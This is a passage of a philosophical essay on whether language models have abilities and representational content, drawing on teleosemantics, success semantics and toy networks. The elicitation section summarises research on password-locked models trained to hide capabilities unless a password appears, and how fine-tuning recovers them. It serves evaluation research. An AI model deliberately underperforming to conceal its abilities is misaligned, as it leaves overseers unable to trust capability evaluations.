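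This creates a difficulty when a model never tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. They want to say that UNIFORM can do almost nothing. But none of its outputs are directed at adding, so the protocol discards them all and no failures remain. If the conditional is read as a plain if-then statement, it is trivially true, and UNIFORM counts as able to add. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when a model attempts few problems, but the definition itself seems to need to require some attempts.

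The test's result for the sorting machine depends on the setting. Since the machine sends even a hollow, light square left, its output isn't directed at sorting by weight. However, Harding and Sharadin say we should consider only changes the system could meet in use. In a factory that never makes hollow squares, an object's weight changes only when its shape does, so the machine passes the test for sorting by weight as well as by shape.

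They accept that a behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that match in all background conditions, and suggest that we may then have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations. That is reasonable advice for an evaluator, but someone who grounds content in abilities has to be careful in following it. If what a model represents determines what it is trying to do, and that determines what it can do, then its abilities can't also explain what it represents, because the explanation would run in Fodor's circle. The behavioural test avoids the circle but leaves some abilities indistinguishable.

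### Elicitation

Suppose a model translates French words badly when asked directly but well when told to imitate a professional translator. Harding and Sharadin's account implies that it could translate all along, because it only has to succeed under one suitable set of background conditions. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, similarly distinguish possessing a capability from exhibiting it. They count a model as possessing a capability if it exhibits that capability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability, as a prompt containing a French–English dictionary would.

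How evaluators prompt a model can matter more than which model they test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that results on certain tasks requiring many actions varied much more with elicitation than with model version (cited in *Frontier Lag*, 2026). A bare report that a model can't do something may therefore reflect only how evaluators tested it.

Training can also change how often a model tries without changing how well it does when it tries. The rate of genuine success is

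P(tries and succeeds) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

Suppose a model attempts 90 percent of requests for hateful text and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, so it produces such text 72 percent of the time. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, to favour responses that people prefer. If it now attempts only 1 percent of the requests but still succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts, it produces such text 0.8 percent of the time. Harding and Sharadin think this is roughly what such training does. They add that if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try, we would want to say that it had removed the ability, even though the conditional might still be true. The model would then be like Lehrer's man with the red sweets.

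One suggestion is to borrow the idea of a practically available action and measure availability by the probability the model gives to texts that would count as performing the action. This gives the idea more content than it has when applied to people. But a language model normally gives every text at least a tiny probability, so availability comes in degrees and someone has to choose a threshold for what counts as available.

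Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because fine-tuning changes the weights. The new model may therefore be able to do something the old one couldn't. But if the tuning took very little computation, they regard its success as indirect evidence that the old model could do it too.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning reveals abilities by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. For coding, the strong model had about seven billion weights and the weak one about one billion. The other main tasks were mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU test. They used 40 percent of each set of problems to train this password lock, 30 percent to try to unlock the model without the password, and 20 percent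 to measure the outcome.

On the tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning also unlocked performance on subjects that the demonstrations didn't cover, even when each subject had its own password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, they recovered most of the performance on coding and on explaining mistakes. They did worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a good solution to reward.

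These results show why a single solved problem can be strong evidence that a model already had a skill. One demonstration can't contain the skill of solving thousands of different problems, so most of that skill must have been in the model beforehand. If one demonstration fails to bring out a skill, that is much weaker evidence that the skill was absent. The ability to answer MMLU questions was present by construction, yet recovering it took hundreds of examples. In a toy task, small models that had never been unlocked needed two to four times as much data as models locked later by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked ones also did little to unlock them.

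Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural cases may differ, partly because they had specifically trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to bring back. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), later work easily unlocked such models by prompting and further training, so success on them is weak evidence of how a method would fare on a model that is harder to unlock. The paper also requires that the model not have lost the ability in the process of hiding it, since no method could then recover it.

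Outside such experiments, no one has a password that reveals a model's hidden abilities. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on a language model that researchers fine-tuned on part of a set of biological terms. Of 379 terms left out of the training, the model went from wrong to right on 22, or 5.8 percent, and these were disproportionately terms for which it had shown signs of latent knowledge before the fine-tuning. The model barely improved on terms without such signs. This suggests that the few gains on unseen terms came mostly from what the model already had, while success on the terms it was trained on could have come from the training data.

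A rise in score after training could reflect a new ability or easier access to an old one. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines capability acquisition as the amount by which a model's best score during fine-tuning exceeds its score beforehand. In one comparison, training only on the names of things briefly raised a score on held-out data from about 13.9 to between 15.6 and 17.7. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed all fail to cleanly separate new abilities from easier access to old ones. It instead seeks to measure, in bits, the task-relevant information that training stores in the weights.

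The most defensible rule seems to be that a network already had an ability before fine-tuning if some reasonable prompt would have made it show that ability. Where nobody can find such a prompt, a large and general improvement from very little training is good evidence that one exists. An ability is probably new if performance improves only as the network is trained on more examples and doesn't extend beyond what they cover. Many cases will fall in between. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning works mainly by strengthening mechanisms that a model already has. A mechanism too weak to give right answers under any prompt is still part of an ability, so it may be a mistake to insist that the whole ability was either present or absent.

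### Does an ability need an agent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for an agent's power to act. On this usage, a fragile glass has no abilities, and neither does a network unless it is an agent. Harding and Sharadin point out that we readily say what enzymes and particle detectors can do, and they mean their analysis to work whether or not models are agents. Whether to restrict the term to agents is partly a verbal choice, but it matters to an account that ties content to agents, as Springle's does. If language models aren't agents, their states have no content on that account, however well the models perform.

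Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models aren't autonomous agents. They draw three conditions for agency from embodied theories of mind. An agent must be a product of its own activity, as a living cell is when it rebuilds itself, it must generate its own norms or goals, and it must be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. These conditions are demanding. Even a delivery robot that navigated skilfully would probably fail the first.

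Developers now connect language models to tools, which makes the case less clear. A system asked to repair a program can run it, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again, perhaps dozens of times. Its outputs change what it receives next, and it can reverse an edit that made things worse. This is closer than giving a single answer to the skills that interested Evans, such as tracking a thing and adjusting to it. It also weakens the objection about interaction, because one request leads to many actions that depend on the results of earlier ones. But the goal still comes from the user and from training, and the system doesn't produce or maintain itself by pursuing it.

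The ability to repair the program may belong to the network and the software around it together. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when this software becomes complex enough, we should count the combined system as a new model. If abilities ground content, the same pattern of activations could have a content in the combined system that it lacks when the network only answers questions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. If so, whether an output is directed at addition depends partly on who is judging, and so does any content attributed on that basis. Harding and Sharadin have a partial defence, since two evaluators who agree on which changes to the input are relevant can run the same test and get the same result. But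 the network doesn't determine which changes are relevant, so the evaluators must agree on that first.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea asks how representing relates to being an agent. Instrumentalists hold that a system represents goals and ways of achieving them if its behaviour fits the right pattern, as in Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". This view requires some coherence, because behaviour that constantly undermined itself would not fit the pattern. Realists hold that representations are real internal states, and their view does not require those states to be coherent. A realist can therefore ask what h1 represents without first deciding whether the sorting machine is an agent.

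In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) thinks that realists should add a requirement of coherence when they explain agency. Someone at a buffet may want both to eat a great deal and to keep their friends' respect. If they keep sacrificing each goal to the other, they will achieve neither, however well they plan each step. An agent therefore needs ways of weighing its goals fairly consistently, and needs them more as its means of pursuing goals become more complex. Shea treats this as a matter of degree, and counts better mechanisms for unity of purpose among the dimensions along which an AI system becomes more of an agent.

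Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, suggest that realists should perhaps assign an agent's representations all together rather than one by one. An account that grounds content in what an agent is positioned to do would have a strong reason to do so. Whether any state had content would then depend on whether the system was enough of an agent, and so partly on how well its goals fitted together. It seems odd for the content of an edge detector in an image classifier to depend on that.

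Such an account would also have to explain agency without relying on representation. Shea's proposal can't do this, because it explains how far a system is an agent partly by what the system represents. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions might, but they exclude language models. A theorist who still wants to assign contents to these networks could leave out agents and describe only what the network, or some part of it, can do. Contents could then belong to single states, as realists want, but the theory would need Harding and Sharadin's thin notion of trying or some other standard of success that doesn't require an agent.

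## Consumer semantics and success semantics

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Ruth Millikan presented a theory of content in a 1984 book and condensed it in the paper "Biosemantics" (1989). On her theory, the splash means danger because diving in response to it helped beavers in the past only when danger was present. This gives a standard of success that doesn't require any beaver to try or intend to do anything. Millikan applies the same standard to signals between two parts of one animal.

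### Producers, consumers and the mapping rule

The theory relies on the idea of a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if it is too malformed to pump any. Millikan explains this by defining an item's function as whatever earlier items of its kind did that accounts for the kind's survival or spread. Hearts get their function from a history of natural selection. Learning can also give things functions, so the idea might apply to trained networks.

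According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, a representation always stands between a producer, which generates it, and one or more consumers, which respond to it. In the splash example, the producer and consumers are whole beavers. Inside an animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a system that controls movement. Selection or learning must have adapted producer and consumer to each other. Beavers would gain nothing by splashing if no others dived in response, and they would waste effort diving at every splash if splashes had nothing to do with danger.

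Each representation also belongs to a set, and a mapping rule pairs the members of the set with states of the world. A splash at a certain place and time goes with danger at that place and time. The dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar has a richer rule:

dance(θ, n) → nectar at angle θ from the sun, at distance d(n)

Here θ is the angle between the bee's run and the vertical, n is the number of waggles, and d(n) is the corresponding distance. Because the rule covers the whole set, a dance can have a content even if no bee has ever performed it.

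There are many rules by which we could pair dances with places. To find the one that fixes content, we look at the past occasions on which the consumers' responses helped to preserve their kind, and ask which correspondence explains how they did so. Bees that flew where the dance directed them brought back food because there was nectar at that spot. Millikan calls this the Normal way for the consumer to perform its function, with a capital N because it need not be the usual way. Very few sperm ever meet an egg, but meeting one is a Normal condition for a sperm to do its job. The definition is then roughly:

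R represents that p if and only if p is what R must correspond to, under the mapping rule, for R's consumer to perform its function in the Normal way.

The correspondence may even fail most of the time. In a review of Millikan's later work, Shea notes that overlooking a predator is so harmful that it is worth acting on signs that merely make a predator more likely. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving and 100 by staying on the surface near a predator. If diving always works, it is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100. Splashes could therefore mean danger even if nearly all of them were false alarms.

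### The frog and the fly

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces an internal signal, and the mechanism that launches the tongue is the signal's consumer. That mechanism's function is to get food into the frog, and it did so in ancestral frogs when the signal corresponded to food where the tongue went. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food there. It doesn't mean that there is a fly, since a fly that gave no nourishment would not have helped those frogs. Nor is it about the light that reaches the frog's eye, since light doesn't feed frogs. The theory thus explains why a state is about a distant thing rather than an intermediate step in the causal chain.

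Karen Neander's rival theory starts from the producer, holding that a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog possessed, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. On her theory, then, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. It represents the object rather than the light because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not vice versa.

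If an experimenter flicks a small black pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it. The signal misrepresents the pellet as food according to Millikan's theory, but according to Neander's, the signal is accurate and the frog is unlucky. Neander still allows for error, for example when a frog with a damaged thalamus snaps at the experimenter's hand or at its own legs.

Neander argues that the contents she assigns suit the science of vision better. Scientists usually explain vision as a process that represents surface features before anything that depends on them, such as whether a thing is edible. Millikan replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise, a tortoise could not see that there is food ahead, because being nutritious is invisible. That reply will persuade only someone who already thinks that tortoises see food as food, and Neander's argument seems better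 if the aim is to explain how the frog's eye works. But her content leaves out food, which we have to mention to explain why frogs have a tongue-launching mechanism connected to their eyes.

### Beliefs, desires and success

Success semantics applies a similar idea to people. Frank Ramsey proposed it in "Facts and Propositions" (1927), a paper with what he called a "pragmatist tendency". J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990.

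 A careful version runs:

The content of a belief is the weakest condition that guarantees, for every desire, that the action the belief and desire together cause will fulfil that desire.

*Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, by Artiga, gives the example of John, who wants a beer, goes to the fridge and takes one. His desire and one of his beliefs caused the action, and the action fulfils the desire if there is beer in the fridge, so according to the formula, that is what he believes. The formula mentions every desire because a single desire may not determine the belief's content. If John had only wanted a cold drink, a bottle of lemonade would have fulfilled his desire. But the same belief would also send him to the fridge when he wanted to give a friend a beer, and lemonade would not fulfil that desire. The word "weakest" rules out contents such as "there is beer in the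 fridge and it is Tuesday", which would also guarantee success.

John's trip also depends on his belief that the fridge is in the kitchen. David Papineau, who defends a version of the theory, therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs. We then work out what one belief contributes by comparing the sets that contain it. But even if all of John's beliefs are true, the floor may give way before he reaches the fridge, and he probably has no belief about the floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear how to change the formula to allow for this.

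The formula also takes the content of desires for granted. Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that led evolution or learning to favour that desire. But people also have entirely new desires, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia, which evolution and learning have not had a chance to favour. Papineau could reply that we build such desires from concepts that got their content in older beliefs and desires, though this reply still needs working out.

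Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, applies success semantics to perceptual states that are simpler than beliefs, instead of to beliefs themselves. To pick up a cup, you have to represent its location, size and weight, or you would not know where to reach, how wide to open your hand or how hard to lift. Nanay calls the perceptual states that attribute such properties pragmatic representations. They are correct if they guide the movement well and incorrect if they guide it badly. The theory is easier to apply to these states because grasping a cup depends on fewer other states than booking a train ticket does.

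Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, doubt that psychologists could find out the contents of pragmatic representations. People can report their beliefs, but these representations are not linguistic and may not be conscious. If we can only infer their contents from the movements they guide, we can't use those contents to explain the movements. Foxall and Pinheiro also point out that an incorrect perception can be useful by accident.

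### Past contributions and present powers

Practical-ability accounts explain representation by what a subject can do now, whereas consumer semantics explains it by what a consumer's predecessors did. The subject is usually a whole person or animal, but the consumer may be only a small part of an animal.

A frog that hatches with a useless tongue has never been able to catch anything, so its visual signal cannot get its content from an ability to catch food. On Millikan's theory, the signal still means frog food, just as a malformed heart still has the function of pumping. The theories also disagree about an accidental duplicate of a healthy frog. The duplicate would have all the frog's abilities, but on Millikan's theory its signals would have no content because it lacks a history. Philosophers call the human version of this case Swampman.

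Artiga explains the contrast using a distinction from biology. A trait is adaptive if it helps its owner now, and it is an adaptation if it exists because it helped in the past. Elephants' tusks are probably adaptations, but they now get elephants killed for their ivory. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by functions, requires only that representing systems be adaptations.

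Ramsey's and Whyte's success semantics is closer to the practical-ability accounts, since it concerns whole agents and what their beliefs would lead them to do. But it appeals to the condition under which an action would succeed, and doesn't require that the agent be able to succeed, so John can believe that there is beer in the fridge even if his fridge is always empty. Papineau's version reintroduces history through desires.

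### A light square on the belt

In the toy sorting machine, we can treat the part of the network that computes h1 as the producer, and the output unit and the machinery that moves the object as the consumer. Suppose training gave this consumer the function of sending heavy objects left. In training, sending a square left kept the error low because the square was heavy. If a square had been light, sending it left would have counted as a mistake. So the condition that explains the consumer's past success is that the object was heavy when h1 was +1 and light when h1 was −1.

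When the hollow, light square goes left, the squared error is (2 − (−2))², or 16. h1 correctly represents the object as square if we base its content on what the producer detects, but wrongly represents it as heavy if we base its content on what the consumer needs. Success semantics agrees with the consumer reading if we treat the machine's task as a desire. But the machine has only one task, so we can't check the result against others as we did with John.

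The two readings don't differ over any number in the network, but the consumer reading also depends on what counted as an error during training, which may not be recoverable from the finished weights. Training the machine to put squares in the left bin, however heavy they were, could have produced the same weights of 2 and 0. In that machine, h1 would mean "square" on the consumer reading, and the hollow square would be in the correct bin. Interpreting a network with consumer semantics therefore requires knowing something about how it was trained.

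### Too many conditions for one success

The frog's ancestors needed oxygen and gravity as well as food, but the signal from the frog's eye surely doesn't mean that there is enough oxygen. One reply is to count only conditions that the consumer needs when the signal is present but not when it is absent. This excludes oxygen, which the frog needs all the time. It also excludes the running of the sorting machine's motor, which is needed whether h1 is +1 or −1.

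Other conditions are harder to exclude. An infected fly would have harmed the frog, and so would stopping to eat beside a crow. Neander objected that on Millikan's theory the signal must mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that matched such a specific condition. The system would then have to be sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows, and nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries that information.

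This reply seems too quick, because Millikan accepts that imperfect, local correlations can carry information. If most flies are healthy, then a small, dark, moving thing is a fairly good sign of healthy food as well as of food. The reply also makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which brings Millikan's view closer to Neander's. Millikan rejects the common description of her theory as one on which the consumer alone determines content, and her later work gives the producer a larger role.

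### Useful falsehoods

Some false beliefs are useful. A man who overestimates his own talent may try harder and do better than he would with an accurate opinion. If the content of a belief is the condition under which it is useful, his false belief may count as true.

A defender of consumer semantics can reply that the false belief doesn't help the believer in the Normal way. Beliefs about our own talents normally help us by matching those talents, so that we attempt what we can do and avoid what we can't, but this one helps by keeping up his spirits. A defender of success semantics can reply similarly, since the formula requires success with every desire. If the believer also wants to avoid embarrassing himself, the same belief may lead him to enter a contest that he loses badly.

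Both replies assume that such beliefs are exceptions. If evolution had favoured inflated opinions of ourselves because they make us persevere, their usefulness would be part of the history that fixes their content. On consumer semantics, they might then mean something like "it is worth trying", which could well be true. That is a strange content to assign to a man's belief that he is a great singer.

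### Are contents too close to needs?

Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show how much the content fixed by a consumer's needs can differ from what a creature seems to perceive. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. The kimu with the mutation enjoy being in B, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads.

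On Millikan's theory, B represents a place free of snorf, because this explains why being in B was useful, though it is natural to say that B represents red. Pietroski adds that if someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Some kimu may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one.

Millikan accepts this result and holds that B represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to see sunrises, and it isn't obvious that the contents of a creature's representations should give it the best possible reasons. The flag case seems to favour Pietroski, since "red" predicts where the kimu will go and "free of snorf" does not. A defender of Millikan can still say that "free of snorf" explains why acting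 on B benefited the kimu in the past.

### Do consumers need information?

We often explain someone's success by saying that they had a true belief. John got his beer because he was right about the fridge. In *Consumers need information* (2007), Shea argued that standard teleosemantics turns such explanations into empty ones. If a true representation is by definition one whose condition for success holds, then we learn little when we hear that an action succeeded because the representation was true. Shea compared this to the doctor in Molière who explains that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The argument, which developed an earlier suggestion by Peter Godfrey-Smith, runs:

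1. Teleosemantics explains true representation by the success of the behaviour it causes.
2. If success explains true representation, true representation cannot explain success.
3. True representation does explain success.
4. Therefore, standard teleosemantics is false.

Shea's remedy was to add a condition on the input side. As well as being the condition for the consumer's past success, the content C must be something that the representation R carries information about, in the sense that

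P(C | R occurs) > P(C | R does not occur)

Shea's condition requires the correlation to hold within some region for a common natural reason, and to help explain why the system evolved. Shea thought the condition could give explanations the substance they lacked because it doesn't mention success. It doesn't change the verdict on the sorting machine, since in training the probability that an object was heavy was 1 when h1 was +1 and 0 when h1 was −1.

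Artiga doubts that such a weak condition can help. Male fireflies of one species fly towards flashes from willing females, but females of a predatory species imitate these flashes and eat the males that come. A male's brain state raises the probability that a mate is present and also that a predator is, so the information it carries doesn't explain why he succeeds when he does. A false representation also carries the same correlational information as a true one of the same type. And a bee's dance that no bee has performed before correlates with nothing, so it would have no content on Shea's condition. Shea could perhaps answer this last objection by measuring the correlation across the whole set of dances.

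Millikan replied in the same year that we can explain successful behaviour by the truth of the representations behind it without mentioning natural information. She does think a kind of local information is needed, but to explain the input to simple representational systems. Artiga adds that premise 2 is false if the successes that fix the content are different from the success being explained. Past successes fix the content, and a true representation with that content can then explain a new success.

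The reply to the charge of circularity works for the beaver. The splash means danger because of what happened to earlier beavers, and today's beaver survived because there was danger and it dived. We can describe the danger without mentioning the dive's success, so the explanation isn't circular. But it leaves out why there was a splash just when there was danger, which depends on how the producer works. Shea was right that an explanation with no input side is incomplete, but it doesn't follow that information has to be part of what content is.

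### Task functions and exploitable relations

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) later developed a theory that doesn't require identifying a consumer. Most brain areas send signals to many others and receive signals back, so there may be no principled way to say which part is the consumer. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, quotes Shea's worry that a consumer-based theory would therefore exclude most of the representations that cognitive scientists attribute to neurons.

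Shea starts from what the whole system achieves. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances, and if there is a suitable reason why it does so. That reason may be natural selection, learning, design, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not do so robustly, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes just meets the condition.

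The system must also produce the outcome through internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world. This relation may be a correlation, as when a condition is more likely to hold when the state occurs, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. For example, if a rat's brain links its states for neighbouring places, and the rat chooses routes by following these links, the pattern of links works as a map. A relation contributes to content only if it directly explains how the system performs its task function.

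Salay objects that Shea shows the value of representational explanations mainly by comparing them with very detailed chains of causes. Goal-directed behaviour can also be explained without mentioning representations, as in dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system and its surroundings change together. Other critics find Shea's conditions too easy to meet. Since his way of determining content resembles Millikan's, it may also face the problem of infected flies and crows.

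In the sorting machine, h1 correlated in training with both shape and weight. The correlation with weight directly explains why heavy objects ended up in the left bin, while the correlation with shape explains this only because shape correlated with weight. So if h1 has a content on Shea's theory, that content is "heavy". But h1 may have no content, because only an object's shape affects where the machine sends it, which makes the machine resemble the plant that responds only to temperature. The case for h1 having a content would be stronger if the machine could also recognise heavy objects in some other way, such as by the sound they make when they land on the belt.

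## Consumers and functions in a trained network

In the toy sorting machine, only one part of the network read h1, so the consumer was easy to identify. A language model has many more candidates. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token of a text into a list of numbers and revise these lists over many layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a small network then revises the result. After the last layer, an output stage turns the latest token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

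Suppose a language model controls a greenhouse roof by reading weather reports and writing commands to open or close it. Let R be a direction in one of the model's middle layers along which activation is large whenever the model reads a report that it is raining. R is a pattern across many units, and *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2021) locates a network's representations at that level. Now suppose the model reads a report that it is raining, activation along R is large, and the roof closes, but the rain stopped an hour ago. Whether R has misrepresented anything depends on what we count as its consumer.

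### Four candidate consumers

Suppose the next layer contributes by copying the information about rain to the place in the text where the command will begin. It can do this properly as long as the report mentions rain, whatever the weather. If the next layer is the consumer, R means something like "the report says that it is raining", and R is accurate this morning.

The output stage receives only what the later layers compute from R. If we count those layers as part of the output stage, their function in training was to give high probabilities to the words that came next in a text. R then means that words suited to rain are likely to follow, which is also accurate this morning. When the model itself is writing the text, R looks more like an instruction to produce such words than a prediction.

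The whole system includes the roof motor and the software that carries out the commands. Closing the roof helps the plants only if it is raining, since otherwise it deprives them of air. If the whole system is the consumer, R means that it is raining, and this morning R is wrong. A gardener would probably want to assign R this content. But R has this content only if looking after the plants is a function of the system, and the model's weights don't determine whether it is.

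The gardener is also a consumer if the model writes "I have closed the roof because it is raining". However, the gardener responds to the sentence, not to R. Engineers could rearrange the model's internal states without changing any of its sentences, and the gardener would have no reason to act differently. A human reader can therefore help give content to the model's words, but doesn't directly give content to R.

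Only the final output enters the loss, so the next layer does well exactly when its result helps later layers lower the loss. It therefore seems best to count everything in the network that R affects as R's internal consumer. Landau and Keren recommend identifying these components by tracing how the parts of a model interact when it carries out a task. They also question whether it makes sense to assess contents without specifying a task. The greenhouse case somewhat supports this doubt, since R is accurate if the task is to continue the text and inaccurate if the task is to look after the plants.

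### Layers that produce and consume

Every middle layer consumes states from earlier layers and produces states for later ones. It can be both a consumer and a producer because a part plays each role in relation to a particular state, and the state it consumes is different from the one it produces.

The number of readers is more of a problem. In most transformers, each layer adds to a token's list instead of replacing it, so a much later layer can still read R. Attention also makes R available at later tokens. One reader might use R to choose the command and another might use it to choose the tense of a verb, and the two uses may need different conditions to hold. Shea allows that one state can have two contents, which may conflict, if it guides behaviour by two routes that became established in different circumstances.

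The choice is much simpler in Word2Vec, an older and very small network that learns to predict missing words from the words around them. The weights leading into its one middle layer give each word a list of numbers, called its embedding. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies consumer semantics to an algorithm for producing embeddings and argues that their descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. We should expect such contents if the consumer's job is to predict words from their neighbours. Mallory also classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states that both describe and direct. He further argues that changing one embedding into another corresponds to changing one content into another, as a systematic mapping rule requires. Umeå University's abstract for a talk of the same title presents Word2Vec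 as a starting point for applying teleosemantics to language models.

Joint training meets Millikan's demand that producer and consumer be adapted to each other, and does so in quite a strong sense. Let the sorting machine learn the weight p that produces h1 as well as the weight a that uses it, and leave out colour:

h1 = p·s

y = a·h1

Since s² is always 1, the squared error is (ap − 2)². Its slope with respect to p is 2a(ap − 2), and its slope with respect to a is 2p(ap − 2), so how each weight changes depends on the other's current value. If p starts at 0, the first step gives p the same sign as a, and h1 then has that sign for squares. Training can end with p = 1 and a = 2 or with p = −1 and a = −2, and the machine sorts equally well either way. But if we join the producer from one of these machines to the consumer from the other, ap is −2, and every training object goes into the wrong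 bin.

Training is not always joint. Engineers sometimes freeze a network and train only a new output layer, so the layer adapts to the network but not the reverse. A probe is the extreme case. It may respond to R very accurately, but it is not a consumer in Millikan's sense, because nothing a probe has done explains why R occurs.

### Does gradient descent confer functions?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleological theories usually take an item's function to be what natural selection "or some other similar process" selected it for. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is similar enough. With an assumption about functions made explicit, their argument is roughly:

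1. A part has a function if the system has that part because of what earlier instances or versions of it did.
2. Training retains weights because they reduce the loss.
3. It doesn't matter that training changes weights in a calculated direction, whereas mutation is random.
4. So a network's weights have functions, which depend on their role in reducing the loss.

Premise 1 is more liberal than the traditional view, on which only things that reproduce can acquire functions through selection. A network doesn't reproduce during training. Garson and Papineau have argued that this restriction is arbitrary, because the reasons for accepting the traditional theory support a version without it. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses this argument and an alternative in Millikan's theory, which lets new things derive functions from whatever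 produced them. For example, a chameleon's skin pattern has the function of matching the background even if no chameleon has had that pattern before, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background. A network might derive functions from its training algorithm in the same way, but those functions would then depend on what people built the algorithm to do.

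Premise 2 needs some repair. Each step of gradient descent overwrites the previous weights, so strictly no set of weights survives. Nor does the algorithm try out rival networks and keep the best. It calculates what a small change would do to the loss, while premise 1 requires that we explain a part by what it or its predecessors actually did. However, the calculation uses what the network actually did. On a single example with desired output t, the slope for the weight on h1 is

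∂L/∂a = 2(y − t)·h1

Each update to a multiplies the network's error on an example by the value of h1 on that example. If h1 had been 0 on every example, a would never have changed. So h1's past contributions help explain why the network now uses h1 as it does.

This isn't true of every state. The unit h2 still copies colour, but once the weight on it reaches 0, the slope for the weight that produces it is 0 too. Training then left that weight unchanged, but didn't keep it because of anything h2 did. Deriving a state's function from training therefore requires checking that state's history as well as the network's.

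Shea gives a reason not to rely on a principle as general as premise 1. A small rock may stay in place on a river bed because it holds up a larger rock that keeps it there, but holding up the larger rock is not its function. Shea therefore relies on a few particular processes, such as natural selection and learning from feedback. Learning from feedback seems a better model for gradient descent than natural selection does. It doesn't require a population, and Shea allows feedback to come in degrees, so getting close to the right result can also reinforce a behaviour.

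Goldstein and Levinstein defend premise 3 by saying that both processes give us a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, since premise 1 doesn't mention where new variants come from. The remaining worry is that the goal belongs to the engineers who chose the loss. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the chain from a language model to the algorithm that optimised it, and then to the people who optimised the algorithm. But although the engineers chose the loss, nobody chose R. A person who trains a dog also chooses what to reward, and we don't conclude that the dog's learned states are only about things in the trainer's mind.

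*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) stresses the differences instead. It describes language models as the first highly sophisticated systems that people have produced without anything resembling the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes behind biological representation. It doesn't try to prove that the models lack representations. "Anything resembling" seems too strong, though, since gradient descent, like learning, gradually adjusts a system in response to its errors.

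Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that weights have functions, whereas contents belong to activations, which are produced afresh for each input. This gap is not serious, because evolution also preserved the frog's visual system and not any particular signal in it. But "reducing the loss" is too general a function for us to work out what R means without knowing what reducing the loss required.

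### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model first learns from a huge body of existing text. In this phase, known as pretraining, engineers score the model's output against the next token of the text:

L = −log₂ P(next token)

If the model gave the writer's next token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. Training then continues with the token the writer used, so the model's outputs have no effect on what it receives next. The model succeeds when it gives a high probability to what somebody wrote, even if what they wrote was false, such as a statement that it was raining on a dry day.

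In reinforcement learning, engineers don't specify the right output. The model samples an output o, it earns a reward r, and in the simplest version each weight w changes by a small step of size η:

w_new = w + η · r · ∂log P(o)/∂w

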